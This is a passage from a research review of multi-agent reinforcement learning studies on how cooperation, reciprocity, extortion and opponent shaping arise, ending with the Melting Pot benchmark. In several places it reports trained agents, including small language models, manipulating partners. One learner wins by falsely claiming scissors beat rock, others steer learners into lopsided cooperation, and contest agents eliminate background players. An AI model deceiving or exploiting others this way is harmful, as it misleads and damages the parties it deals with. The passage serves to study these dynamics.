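Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, used a game called Coins, in which two players, each with their own colour, move around a small board collecting coins. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of that player's colour. Because cooperating and defecting are not single moves in this game, Lerer and Peysakhovich first trained one policy to maximise the joint score and another to play selfishly. Their tit-for-tat-like teacher follows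 the first policy and keeps a running total of what its partner has gained by deviating from that policy. When the total passes a threshold, the teacher plays selfishly until the partner has lost more than it gained, then returns to cooperation.

Lerer and Peysakhovich then gave a new, selfish learner one of three fixed partners. With an unconditional cooperator, it learned to grab every coin. It learned the same with a selfish partner, but slowly, because that partner left it few coins to practise on. With the tit-for-tat-like teacher, it learned to leave coins of the other colour alone, and both players ended up with more points. They tried to repeat this in a modified version of the video game Pong, but the training was too unstable.

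Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, compared the two kinds of cooperative partner. They used a prisoner's dilemma that pays 4 for exploiting a cooperator and otherwise has the usual payoffs. Two copies of a standard learner earned a combined 2 points a round. When the same kind of learner was paired with a frozen agent that defects for a set period after its partner fails to cooperate, it cooperated, and the combined reward rose to 5.99 out of a possible 6. With a partner trained only to cooperate, the learner earned 3.7 points a round and its partner earned 0.7.

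Both of these teachers punish for several moves, much as Punisher does, and both succeeded. This suggests that long punishments don't fully explain Punisher's failure, and makes the presence of a second learner, or the short training, seem more important.

Punishment helps less when the problem is dividing up work. Morri and colleagues also used a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing. Two standard learners collected a joint reward of about 14. A learner and a reciprocator collected 16, and a learner and an unconditional cooperator collected 18, although results varied a good deal between runs. The reciprocator spent much of its effort zapping the other player, which disables that player for a few rounds and so also stops it from cleaning.

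Language models trained by reinforcement learning respond to fixed partners in much the same way. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to maximise its own reward against a frozen partner. In the game, two players exchange messages about how much each values a pile of coins, then propose a split. The values depend on a hand of rock, paper or scissors. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, the learner's reward rose steadily while its partner's fell. In some conversations the learner claimed that scissors beat rock, so it should get the coins, and the larger model accepted this. The learner could not gain at its partner's expense in this way against a frozen model trained to reciprocate, and it came to cooperate.

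A group that is kind to newcomers however they behave therefore teaches them to exploit it. To learn to cooperate, a learner needs to find that how others treat it depends on its own behaviour.

### When a bad name follows the defector

In a society of tit-for-tat players, only the victim of a defection retaliates. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021), the defector's later partners can also respond. Ten agents meet in random pairs for single rounds, and each carries a public label, good or bad. After every encounter, a central observer relabels both players by a rule called stern judging. A player is good if it cooperated with a good partner or defected against a bad one, and bad otherwise. Stern judging is closer than tit-for-tat to a norm in Li and colleagues' sense, because it publicly classifies acts and distinguishes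 justified from unjustified defection.

The rule achieved little by itself. The ten Q-learners mostly defected, because a good label is worth nothing when nobody pays attention to labels, and they did hardly better than under a rule that labelled everyone bad. Cooperating took 1 point from an agent and gave its partner 5, a ratio at which imitation-based models predict about 70% cooperation in such a group.

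Anastassacos and colleagues then replaced some learners with fixed agents that cooperate only with partners labelled good. Cooperation rose suddenly once fixed agents made up 20% of the population, or two agents out of ten, and populations of other sizes needed the same share. A rough calculation, not from their paper, gives the same figure. A good label earns a learner 5 points whenever its next partner is a fixed agent. With two fixed agents among a learner's nine possible partners, the label is worth 1.1 points on average, just above the 1 point a learner gives up by cooperating. With one fixed agent, it is worth only 0.6. In a large population the break-even share is one fifth, the same as the c/b threshold.

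The learners came to follow the same rule as the fixed agents. In this society, an agent that cooperates with a bad partner loses its own good label, so unconditional cooperation is a disadvantage. Unlike tit-for-tat, stern judging therefore gives learners a reason to keep refusing to cooperate with defectors.

These results depend on the central observer. In another version, a randomly chosen agent judged each encounter, and the learners had to learn how to judge as well as how to play. Even when half the population was fixed, the learners cooperated only 30% of the time. Judging earned them no reward, so they had little to learn from. Adding a bonus for policies that would do well against themselves raised cooperation to 80%.

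### Learners on a grid

In larger groups a learner may meet only the few members around it, so it matters who those neighbours are. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality*, placed 10,000 players on a 100 by 100 grid, where each plays its four nearest neighbours. Mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection 0. When one player defects against a cooperator, the defector gets 1.1 and the cooperator loses 0.1, so the temptation to defect is small. A Q-learner sees its own last move and the number of neighbours who cooperated, then makes one move against all four. The fixed players use a loose version of tit-for-tat, in which each copies the last move of one randomly chosen neighbour and plays it against all four.

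A grid of only Q-learners settled at 29% cooperation. A grid of only tit-for-tat players stayed at roughly 50%, where it started. An even mixture of the two reached 86%, and cooperation was almost complete when more than 80% of the players used tit-for-tat.

Sheng and colleagues also sorted the learners by how many of their neighbours were tit-for-tat players. Learners with none preferred to defect in every situation. With one such neighbour they began to cooperate in some situations, and with two or more they preferred to cooperate in all of them. A threshold of two is plausible given the payoffs. Defecting gains a learner 0.1 from each neighbour, or 0.4 altogether. Each tit-for-tat neighbour has a one in four chance of copying the defection, which would make the learner lose 1.1 in the next round. After discounting, the expected loss is about 0.25 per tit-for-tat neighbour, so two are needed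 to outweigh the gain. Two was also the number in the society of 2018, but this is a coincidence, since a stronger temptation to defect would require more tit-for-tat neighbours.

Learners also influence the norm-keepers. When a learner begins to cooperate, its tit-for-tat neighbours copy its cooperation and spread it to others. Tit-for-tat players by themselves only pass their initial moves back and forth, which is why a few learners were enough to bring a grid of them to nearly full cooperation. Cooperation remained lowest between neighbouring learners.

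#### When more conditional cooperators mean less cooperation

In *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2025), the fixed players cooperate only if at least a certain number of their neighbours did so in the previous round. The grid and payoffs are the same as in the earlier study. Learners on their own cooperated 47% of the time, compared with 29% in that study, although the two designs differ only in details such as what a learner observes. Small differences between mixtures should therefore be interpreted cautiously.

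Adding conditional cooperators with thresholds of 0, 1 or 2 raised the overall level of cooperation. At thresholds of 0 and 1, however, the learners cooperated less than they had when playing only each other, and less still as the share of conditional cooperators grew. Conditional cooperators with such low thresholds hardly react to a single defection, so learners could exploit them. The overall level rose in these cases only because it included the fixed players. With a threshold of 4, a conditional cooperator needs every neighbour to cooperate, and adding more conditional cooperators reduced cooperation throughout.

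At a threshold of 3, cooperation increased only until conditional cooperators made up about 30% of the population. It then declined as their share grew, and a grid made up entirely of them ended in complete defection. Half of all players cooperate at the start, so a player has only a 31% chance that at least three of its four neighbours cooperate. Most conditional cooperators therefore defect in the next round, and even fewer meet the threshold after that.

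Learners can stop this decline if the conditional cooperators are spread thinly. Zhao and colleagues found that learners then cooperate more than they would among themselves, because this keeps their conditional neighbours cooperating and raises their own long-run payoff. But if two of a conditional cooperator's neighbours are themselves conditional cooperators that have begun to defect, the other two cannot bring the count to three. When conditional cooperators make up 30% of the population, about 35% of them have two or more neighbours of their own kind, compared with about 92% when they make up 70%. Learners surrounded by players they cannot get to cooperate gain nothing by cooperating, so they defect too, which removes the remaining support for cooperation. In a neighbourhood with three cooperators, counting themselves, learners' estimates on average favoured cooperating when the share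 was 30% and defecting when it was 70%.

The decline was abrupt when every player switched roles at random, acting as a conditional cooperator in some rounds and as a learner in others. Cooperation fell from about 75% to 25% when the probability of acting as a conditional cooperator passed 0.33, and disappeared at about 0.41. Near the first drop, the same settings could produce either the high or the low level. When the payoff for exploiting a cooperator exceeded about 1.18, everyone defected in every mixture.

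### Norm-keepers that cannot learn

The grids are large, but the society of 2018 never had more than a few members, and most of the teachers had only one pupil. In nearly all of this work, the norm-keepers also follow their rule however much this reduces their rewards, which real members of a group might not do. Once the learners around a tit-for-tat player all cooperate, it would earn just as much by cooperating unconditionally, so if it could also learn, its rewards would give it no reason to stay ready to retaliate.

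In some experiments, the norm-keepers learn too. Morri and colleagues had the teacher learn its cooperative and defecting policies while playing against its pupil, and the joint reward in the prisoner's dilemma again reached 5.99. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) trained reciprocating agents alongside selfish ones, and the whole group behaved more pro-socially in a two-player game and in five-player games. In both cases, however, the designers had built in the tendency to reciprocate, so the agents that had it could learn how to reciprocate but could not learn to stop.

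None of these experiments tested the newly cooperative learners with unfamiliar partners, away from their norm-keepers, so it remains unknown whether the learners in the 2018 society became reciprocators or unconditional cooperators.

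## Experiments that train agents on a varied pool of partners

Fixed tit-for-tat players lead a learner to cooperate by punishing its defections immediately. A learner can also learn to cooperate without them if its training accounts for how its actions change its partner's later behaviour. Researchers call such learners learning-aware.

The best-known early method is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that a LOLA agent explicitly models its partner to account for how its own actions affect the partner's updates. LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, but Anastassacos and Musolesi objected that the method needs direct access to the partner's parameters.

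### Learning through Probing

In their alternative, Learning through Probing, each agent has two components, a probe and a player. The two agents' probes play each other and sort the recorded rounds by the pair of moves, so that all rounds of mutual defection, for example, form one group. The probes then learn from a single group, play again, learn again, and continue in this way for five updates. This produces a short record of where a given pair of moves leads when both sides learn from it. The player, which plays the real matches, trains on the total

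R = r₁ + ηr₂ + η²r₃ + η³r₄ + η⁴r₅

in which the later rewards come after further updates. The weight η sets how much the partner's future changes count. At η = 0 the method is plain Q-learning.

Pairs of agents with a weight of 0.01 or 0.5 learned to defect. At 0.7, behaviour began to depart from pure defection, and at 0.99 the pairs reliably earned the full-cooperation score. Anastassacos and Musolesi place the switch from defection to cooperation at about 0.7 for this game, although they tested only those four values.

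A rough calculation, not taken from the paper, gives a similar figure. Suppose exploiting the partner earns 5 once and then 1 after every later update, because the partner has learned to defect, while cooperation always earns 3. Cooperation then earns more in total if η is above 0.52. If the partner takes one update longer to react, the agent collects 5 twice, and η has to be above 0.85. The switch should therefore depend on the payoffs and on how fast the partner learns.

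Against fixed strategies, the probing agents did about as well as ordinary Q-learners. They scored 300 points in 100 rounds against tit-for-tat and Punisher, and slightly less than the Q-learners against Sneaky and Prober. However, two learners first need a practice phase, in which each one's probe reveals how it will change. This is the method's weakness, because an unfamiliar partner has no reason to take part.

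### Extortion

Cooperation is also not the most profitable way to treat a partner that learns. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* credits William Press and Freeman Dyson with discovering strategies that can manipulate and extort an opponent while remembering only the previous round. An extortion strategy, as *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) defines it, guarantees that the player's surplus, the amount it earns above the payoff for mutual defection, exceeds its partner's by a fixed percentage.

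With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, for example, a player can keep its surplus at three times its partner's. It cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after the partner has exploited it, and 7/26 after it has exploited the partner. After mutual defection it always defects. Over a long match, the average payoffs per round are:

| How often the partner cooperates | Extortioner | Partner |
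|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

A partner that tries only to raise its own score should always cooperate, even though the extortioner then gains three times as much. A gradient learner would move toward full cooperation on its own.

The extortioner could earn 5 a round from an unconditional cooperator by always defecting, but the partner would then have no reason to keep cooperating. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) points out that extortion is mostly not a best response to what the partner is doing, and benefits the extortioner only because the partner adapts. It also argues that reinforcement learners will generally not comply fully. Two fixed extortioners earn only 1 each, since each holds the other's surplus at zero.

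### From extortion to cooperation

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found that extortioners can end up cooperating if they keep learning. They described each player by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible pairs of moves in the previous round. Ordinary learners updated these probabilities after every game, while learning-aware agents updated theirs only after a series of games, so they could observe how their behaviour changed the ordinary learners.

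Meulemans and colleagues found that learning-aware agents learned to extort ordinary learners, even when they started as pure defectors. When two of these extortioners were then paired, both became cooperative. Their explanation is that an extortioner rewards its partner for cooperating more, so when two extortioners are both still learning, each pushes the other to cooperate.

*Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) supports part of this explanation. An extortioner that adapts to a fixed partner of an "unbending" type, such as win-stay, lose-shift, gives up its unfair share and eventually behaves like tit-for-tat. The best tournament strategies in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) extort weak opponents and cooperate with strong ones. A strategy that remembers only one round cannot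 do both.

Meulemans and colleagues found that learning-aware agents needed ordinary learners in the group to reach cooperation. When trained only with one another, the learning-aware agents could not escape mutual defection. None of them changed during the series of games that the others observed, so they received no information about how their behaviour affects a learner. In a mixed group, the ordinary learners gave them a reason to move from defection to extortion, and the other learning-aware agents gave them a reason to go on to cooperate.

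The same argument explains an odd result with LOLA. Agents that simulated a few of their partner's learning steps cooperated, while agents that simulated many tried to extort each other and scored poorly. After many simulated steps, the imagined partner no longer resembles another LOLA agent, so the agent treats it as a simple learner and tries to exploit it.

### A varied pool without labels

In this design, the experimenter has to divide the agents into fast, ordinary learners and slow, learning-aware ones. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), a team that overlaps with Meulemans's, removed this division in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They argued that a single agent can play both parts, because it adapts quickly within a game through in-context learning and slowly across games as training changes its parameters.

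Their agents are sequence models, networks that read the whole history of a game before choosing each move. Each agent plays half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy defined by five randomly drawn probabilities. A game lasts 100 rounds, and the agent receives no label identifying its partner's type. An agent that cooperates loses 1 point and gives its partner 2, so the c/b threshold is 0.5, as in Wolfe and Plotkin's main simulations.

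Weis and colleagues used two training methods. One was A2C, a standard form of reinforcement learning in which each agent simply maximises its own reward. In the other, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), a network learns to predict the moves and rewards in a game. The agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and favours moves that lead to higher rewards. The outcomes were the same for both:

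| Training partners | Agent knows who its partner is | Outcome between learners |
|---|---|---|
| Learners and random fixed strategies | No | Cooperation |
| Learners and random fixed strategies | Yes | Mutual defection |
| One other learner | No | Mutual defection |

Unlike the norm-keepers of the earlier experiments, most of the fixed strategies here probably reward defection. Only about one in eight of the random strategies in Wolfe and Plotkin's model reciprocated strongly enough to make cooperation more rewarding than defection. The partners in this pool also react to their own last move, but that is unlikely to make cooperation the best response to most of them. The agents therefore did not learn to cooperate simply by imitating or obeying a cooperative majority.

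Weis and colleagues argue that the variety forces an agent to work out during each game whom it is facing. An agent that already knows its partner's five probabilities can choose the best response from the first round, so it never has to learn this skill. Another learner can steer an agent only if that agent adapts during the game. Without such adaptation, the pair is in the same position as two ordinary learners.

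### The evidence for each step

Weis and colleagues tested whether training with varied partners teaches an agent to adapt. They trained a PPI agent only against random fixed strategies, then paired it with specific ones. Within a game, the agent quickly moved to the best response to each strategy.

They then froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it alone. The frozen agent could still adapt during a game through in-context learning, which allowed the new agent to learn to extort it, steering it into cooperation on unequal terms. The PPI extortioner earned about 0.9 points a round, slightly less than the 1 point from full mutual cooperation, but more than its victim. With A2C, the extortioner earned about 1.25, apparently through a more irregular strategy tailored to its partner's weaknesses.

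Finally, they took two agents that had learned to extort and trained them against each other. Within a game, each drew more cooperation out of the other. The parameter updates then reinforced this, and the PPI pairs became cooperative over training.

The A2C pairs were less reliable. They moved towards cooperation at first, but in some of the five runs they later fell back into defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Another possible reason is that the two agents no longer met any fixed strategies, so they had less need to keep adapting within a game. A2C agents reached cooperation in the full pool, where they continued to meet such strategies.

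There is also some evidence that the same steps occur in the full pool. Partway through training, both kinds of agent tried to extort other learners at the start of a game, and cooperation rose as the game went on. They mostly defected against fixed strategies that did not reciprocate.

The comparisons in the table are less conclusive about the mechanism. Without labels, an agent cannot at first distinguish a learner from a fixed strategy, so habits it acquires with the few reciprocating strategies may carry over to learners. With labels, it can cooperate with those strategies and still defect against every learner. Labels could therefore destroy cooperation even without extortion. For PPI, removing the fixed strategies also changed the network's initial training data from games between those strategies to random sequences of moves. The A2C comparison does not have this problem.

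The main result comes from ten runs of one two-player game, using small networks with 128 memory units. The final evaluation also uses the same kinds of partners as training. A partner with a longer memory or a different learning method might respond differently to extortion. The frozen agent's result is another reason for caution, because the ability to adapt that leads two learners to cooperate can leave an agent open to a partner trained specifically to exploit it.

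### Richer games and language models

The closest evidence from a richer game comes from Meulemans and colleagues, who tested the earlier, learning-aware agents in a two-player version of the game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. Learning-aware agents got ordinary learners to clean more and zap less. The ordinary learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods, because there were more apples to collect. When learning-aware agents trained with both ordinary learners and one another, they divided the cleaning more evenly and zapped each other less.

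Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a network to update an agent's behaviour after each match, using only the agent's own experience and payoffs. The agent's training partners were copies of itself, ordinary learners, and players that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. The researchers later added opponents trained to exploit the agent.

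In the prisoner's dilemma, the resulting agent, DUOS, cooperated far less with ordinary learners than with copies of itself. After 50 matches, an ordinary learner playing against DUOS cooperated in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in only 16.4%. Lee and colleagues then replayed the matches with DUOS using its final strategy from the first match onwards. The learner cooperated just 14.1% of the time, so its earlier cooperation depended on how DUOS changed over time, not on DUOS's final strategy alone. Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 93.4% of rounds.

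However, the cooperation between copies is weak evidence for Weis and colleagues' argument, because whenever DUOS trained with a copy, both were credited with the average of their two scores, so neither could benefit at the other's expense. In the more complex Coin Game, DUOS ended up learning much like an ordinary agent and did not steer its partner. Lee and colleagues suspect that the form of the update rule was too restrictive for that game.

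They also let the DUOS agent that had trained on the prisoner's dilemma play Chicken, in which going straight beats a partner who swerves but both players get nothing if neither swerves. Agents from two other methods, M-FOS and SHAPER, had trained only against ordinary learners and kept going straight. DUOS did not yield to them, so they mostly crashed. Agents used to exploiting learners can evidently remain deadlocked with a partner that does not yield.

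Language models can steer a learning partner as well. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. One model in each pair updated after every game of 20 rounds, while the other updated only after five games and received a running count of past outcomes. The slower model earned 3.96 points per round and its partner 0.10. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other and earned 1 point each per round. The slower model kept its advantage whether its partner started out more or less inclined to cooperate.

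This is harsher than extortion in Press and Dyson's sense, under which the partner always earns more by cooperating. Here the partner would have earned more by defecting in every round. So would the ordinary learner that faced DUOS; the cooperation rates imply that it earned at most about 0.6 points a round by the end. Both learners kept cooperating after cooperation had stopped benefiting them.

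How a shaping agent uses its influence depends on its own payoffs. Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the slower model's rewards so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome. The slower model then led its partner to cooperate in every run, although the partner's payoffs were unchanged.

Piche and colleagues ran the closest test of whether a varied pool of partners is enough to make language models cooperate. They trained their models against current and earlier versions of themselves, and added a learning-aware term to the update. This term favours moves that help the partner if the agent has recently been doing better than expected, and moves that hurt the partner if it has been doing worse. Models trained with both the pool and the term averaged 2.96 points a round in the prisoner's dilemma, close to the 3 points for full cooperation. Models trained with the pool alone averaged 1.0,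 and every run ended in defection.

The pool did help in a game about dividing items without communication, where models trained with the learning-aware term but without earlier versions to play against fell back to greedy behaviour. Even with the complete method, two of eight runs ended in greedy play. These results are compatible with those of Weis and colleagues, because past versions of one model are probably much more alike than strategies drawn at random. But they show that adding more partners is not enough if those partners all come from the same training.

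## Tests that put trained groups among unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together can settle on habits that outsiders don't share. For example, drivers can keep to either side of the road as long as they all keep to the same one, so self-play gives a group no reason to choose the side used elsewhere.

In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) built a small traffic game. Ten agents moved around a grid, earning 1 point for each goal they reached and losing 5 for each collision with another agent. Over 20 separate training runs, some groups learned to keep left and others learned to keep right. Every group did well when its own members played together, but an agent from a left-driving group earned less when it joined nine agents from a right-driving group.

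Their remedy was to show the agent a few examples of the real group's behaviour before it trained. Each example pairs a situation s with the action a that a member of the group took in it. The agent then trains by self-play as usual, but it maximises

expected reward + λ Σ log π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the agent would take the same action, and the sum runs over all the examples. The weight λ was 1 in the experiments. Twenty examples, two for each driver, were enough to lead training to the right side of the road, and the newcomer earned nearly as much as an agent that had trained with the group from the start. Agents that only imitated the 20 examples drove badly. So few examples cannot teach anyone to drive, but they can settle which of two conventions is in force, and self-play teaches the rest.

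The method also worked when there were far more possible conventions. In a communication game, a speaker sees which of three landmarks is the target and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, which has to go there. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, and agents from separate training runs could not understand each other. Imitation alone was enough for the speaker, which has only three symbols to learn, but it failed for the listener, which also has to learn how to move. The combined method worked for the listener with relatively few examples.

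In a version of the stag hunt, two players could eat plants for 1 point each or catch a stag together for 5 points each. Pairs trained by self-play never learned to hunt together, because hunting earns nothing while the partner is still learning. Agents given a moderate number of examples from hunters often did learn to hunt together. Observing a group can therefore lead a learner to a convention it would almost never find by itself.

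In all these games, everyone wants to coordinate. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues studied games with several cooperative outcomes, where the players disagree about which is best. In such games, agents that train separately can each learn to cooperate yet fail to cooperate with each other. Lerer and Peysakhovich's method also needs examples in advance from a group with stable habits, and their agents stop learning once they join the group.

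### The Melting Pot protocol

Melting Pot, a collection of games and tests from DeepMind, covers many more kinds of stranger. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. Each game world, with its map and rules, is called a substrate, and researchers may train their agents in it for as long as they like. The trained group is called the focal population. In the test, some of its members enter the same world with a background population of ready-made agents they have never met. The combination of a substrate and a background population is called a scenario.

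The agents have therefore trained in the same physical environment, and only their partners are new. They cannot update their parameters during the test, but they can remember and react to what has happened in the current episode. The score is the average return (total reward) of the focal players alone.

In resident scenarios, the focal players are in the majority, which tests whether their cooperation survives the arrival of a few outsiders. In visitor scenarios, the focal players are outnumbered and have to work out the local conventions by watching. Other scenarios have equal numbers of focal players and outsiders, and in a "universalization" test, copies of a single trained agent fill every place.

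Focal players are drawn independently from the trained group, so the group cannot rely on a fixed division of labour. In one game, players have to keep two chemical reaction cycles running. Agents trained with OPRE, a method designed for multi-agent games, earned 237.9 points each with their training group, but only 1.5 when copies of one agent had to fill every role.

The original suite had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios.

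### From training to score in Clean Up

Clean Up is a seven-player version of the game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. A player earns 1 point for each apple it eats, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. Leibo and colleagues trained groups of seven with three reinforcement learning methods, OPRE, the widely used A3C and the newer V-MPO. Each method had a selfish version, in which an agent maximised its own reward, and a prosocial version, in which the agents shared their rewards and so each maximised the group's average.

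The table gives the average return per focal player for V-MPO. For comparison, it includes an agent that moves at random and an "exploiter", a selfish agent trained directly in the test scenario.

| Situation | Selfish | Prosocial | Random | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home, seven focal players | 0.0 | 188.6 | 0.1 | – |
| Three visitors, four bots that mainly clean | 280.5 | 354.5 | 69.1 | 722.6 |
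| Four residents, three bots that never clean | 0.0 | 28.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Three visitors, four bots that alternate, cleaning first | 137.7 | 185.1 | 32.3 | 385.9 |
| Three visitors, four bots that alternate, eating first | 93.9 | 159.3 | 23.8 | 225.6 |
| Six residents, one bot that cleans if one other player does | 65.8 | 250.5 | 29.0 | 160.3 |
| Five residents, two bots that clean if two others do | 81.8 | 271.7 | 42.0 | 256.1 |
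| Six residents, one bot that cleans if two others do | 21.3 | 224.7 | 18.4 | 126.1 |
| Seven copies of one agent | 0.9 | 13.5 | 0.0 | – |

The selfish agents collected no apples in their own group because nobody cleaned the river, but they collected 280.5 each when placed with bots that cleaned it. A good result among unfamiliar partners may therefore reflect the partners' behaviour more than the agents' own.

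The prosocial agents did well with the partners they had trained with, but three free riders reduced their return by 85%. Part of this loss may come from the way the focal players are drawn. Suppose that two of the seven trained agents did all the cleaning during training. Four independent draws would then miss both of them about a quarter of the time, and the river would stay dirty. This division of labour would also explain the low return for seven copies of one agent, since most of those groups would contain no cleaners.

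Leibo and colleagues then converted returns into scores, giving 0 to the worst of the agents they compared in each scenario and 1 to the best. Prosocial V-MPO scores 0.44 when visiting the bots that mainly clean, because the exploiter earned twice as much. It scores 1 with the free riders, because no other agent got more than 28.4 apples. Its average over the seven scenarios with bots is about 0.79, which doesn't show that cooperation almost collapsed in one of them.

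### Whether prosocial training makes agents exploitable

The clearest evidence that it can comes from Commons Harvest, a game for sixteen players in which a patch of apples never grows back once somebody has eaten the last one. Leibo and colleagues added bots that harvest greedily and often zap other players. The returns for A3C and V-MPO were:

| Training | At home | With two greedy bots | With six greedy bots |
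|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, selfish | 16.1 | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| A3C, prosocial | 51.2 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| V-MPO, selfish | 16.3 | 16.2 | 15.9 |
| V-MPO, prosocial | 65.7 | 24.5 | 13.4 |

The prosocial groups had learned to leave apples for later, and the bots ate those apples. The selfish groups had few apples left to lose because they had already ruined their own orchard.

Leibo and colleagues also attribute their results in an eight-player stag hunt to prosocial agents learning only to cooperate, which leaves them open to defectors. Prosocial OPRE agents earned 41.6 when playing with the agents they trained with, compared with 29.5 for selfish ones. A prosocial agent visiting a population that never hunts stags earned 2.4, hardly more than a random player, while a selfish one earned 26.4.

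But exploitation cannot fully explain the prosocial agent's poor results, because it also did badly among committed stag hunters, earning 16.4, less than half of what the selfish agent earned. A rule of the game may partly explain this. When two players earn the same from an encounter, the one who started it stays and the other is out for 200 steps. Agents that share all their rewards have no reason to care which of them stays, so they may never have learned to start an encounter before their partner does.

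Prosocial training has another weakness, which affects agents even among the partners they trained with. An agent that receives the group's average reward gets points whatever it does, so it has difficulty learning which of its own actions helped. Some agents become lazy as a result. However, background players tended to earn more with prosocial agents than with selfish ones.

Across the suite, prosocial versions scored lower on average than selfish ones in both 2021 and 2022. Results for individual games varied more between the two years. In the 2022 tests, Agapiou and colleagues found that prosocial agents did best in Clean Up, the stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma and the open version of Commons Harvest. Both the tests and the training set-up had changed since 2021, so the weakness seen in that year's stag hunt is not an inevitable result of sharing rewards.

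The ranking of the methods changed too. V-MPO came first in 2021, followed by OPRE and A3C. In 2022 an updated A3C, renamed ACB, came first and OPRE last. Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason is a component that rescales rewards, which only V-MPO had in the first round and all three had in the second. If they are right, V-MPO's original lead came more from a technical detail of training than from any ability to deal with unfamiliar partners.

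### What a score can hide

An agent can score well by keeping out of everyone's way. In Melting Pot's cooking games, players prepare soup together in a cramped kitchen. None of the groups in the 2021 tests learned to cook, and they scored zero when playing among themselves. But a single agent from one of these groups scored about 200 in a kitchen with three competent bots, because every player is rewarded for each soup. An agent moving at random scored 198.6. In one of the 2022 cooking tests, the random agent outscored every trained agent because the trained ones got in the bots' way.

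Something similar may happen in Allelopathic Harvest, a test of local conventions in which berries ripen faster when most bushes have the same colour. Four visitors who prefer red berries join twelve bots that plant green ones, and the sensible choice is to accept green. Selfish A3C agents earned 137.5 as visitors and 63.8 at home. But a visitor can benefit from the green bushes without planting any, so the high return does not show that the agents recognised the convention and joined in.

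Scores also depend on the agents used for comparison. In the Coins game, where players lose points when a partner takes coins of their colour, the random agent did so badly in 2022 that every trained agent received a high score. But when Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play, they found that none had learned to cooperate. The average return is also the same whether the focal players share their rewards equally or one of them takes everything.

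The unfamiliar partners are a hand-picked sample. Designers decide how a bot should behave, train it with rewards for that behaviour, and discard it if it fails a check of 10 to 30 episodes. They use a short script to control bots with more complicated behaviour, such as starting to clean when others clean. This makes the tests easier to interpret, but the bots can behave oddly. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, "grim reciprocators" respond to defection by defecting against everyone for the rest of the episode, including players who have done nothing wrong.

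Some abilities are hard to test this way because nobody knows how to train a bot that has them. One version of Commons Harvest has rooms with two entrances, so two players must each trust the other to guard one entrance and not overharvest. Leibo and colleagues could not train bots to trust, so during training they penalised bots for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. The resulting bots stay on their own side and are reliable partners without trusting anyone.

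A paper can report Melting Pot results without testing its agents with unfamiliar partners. *CoDreamer* (2024), a study of agents that communicate while learning, trained and evaluated its agents only in the original games and left out the test scenarios.

### The 2023 contest

A 2023 competition with more than 600 participants made the difference between scoring well and cooperating obvious. In *Melting Pot Contest*, their report on the competition, Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) define cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also benefit others, across many environments and partners. But the competition ranked teams only by the average return of their own agents.

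Teams submitted a group of agents for each of four games: Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, an eight-player prisoner's dilemma, and Territory: Rooms, in which players claim land and can invade their neighbours. They could develop their agents on 22 public scenarios. The final test used 51 hidden scenarios, although teams had already received scores on 12 of them during a ten-day practice phase. Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best earlier method.

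The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each game instead of using learning, with functions that distinguished its own agents from the background players, avoided zaps and found the shortest path to a goal. The team could watch its agents play, find a weakness and fix it by hand, which was practical because the games' rules are fairly easy to understand. Other successful teams used reinforcement learning with extra rewards for useful behaviour, trained their agents on a shared reward, or combined imitation with reinforcement learning.

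Trivedi and colleagues also found that teams with high returns often left the background players with poor ones, and that the problem was worst with hand-written rules. In one recording from the territory game, two agents from the same team eliminate the only background player and then divide the land peacefully between themselves, which was a success by the contest's measure.

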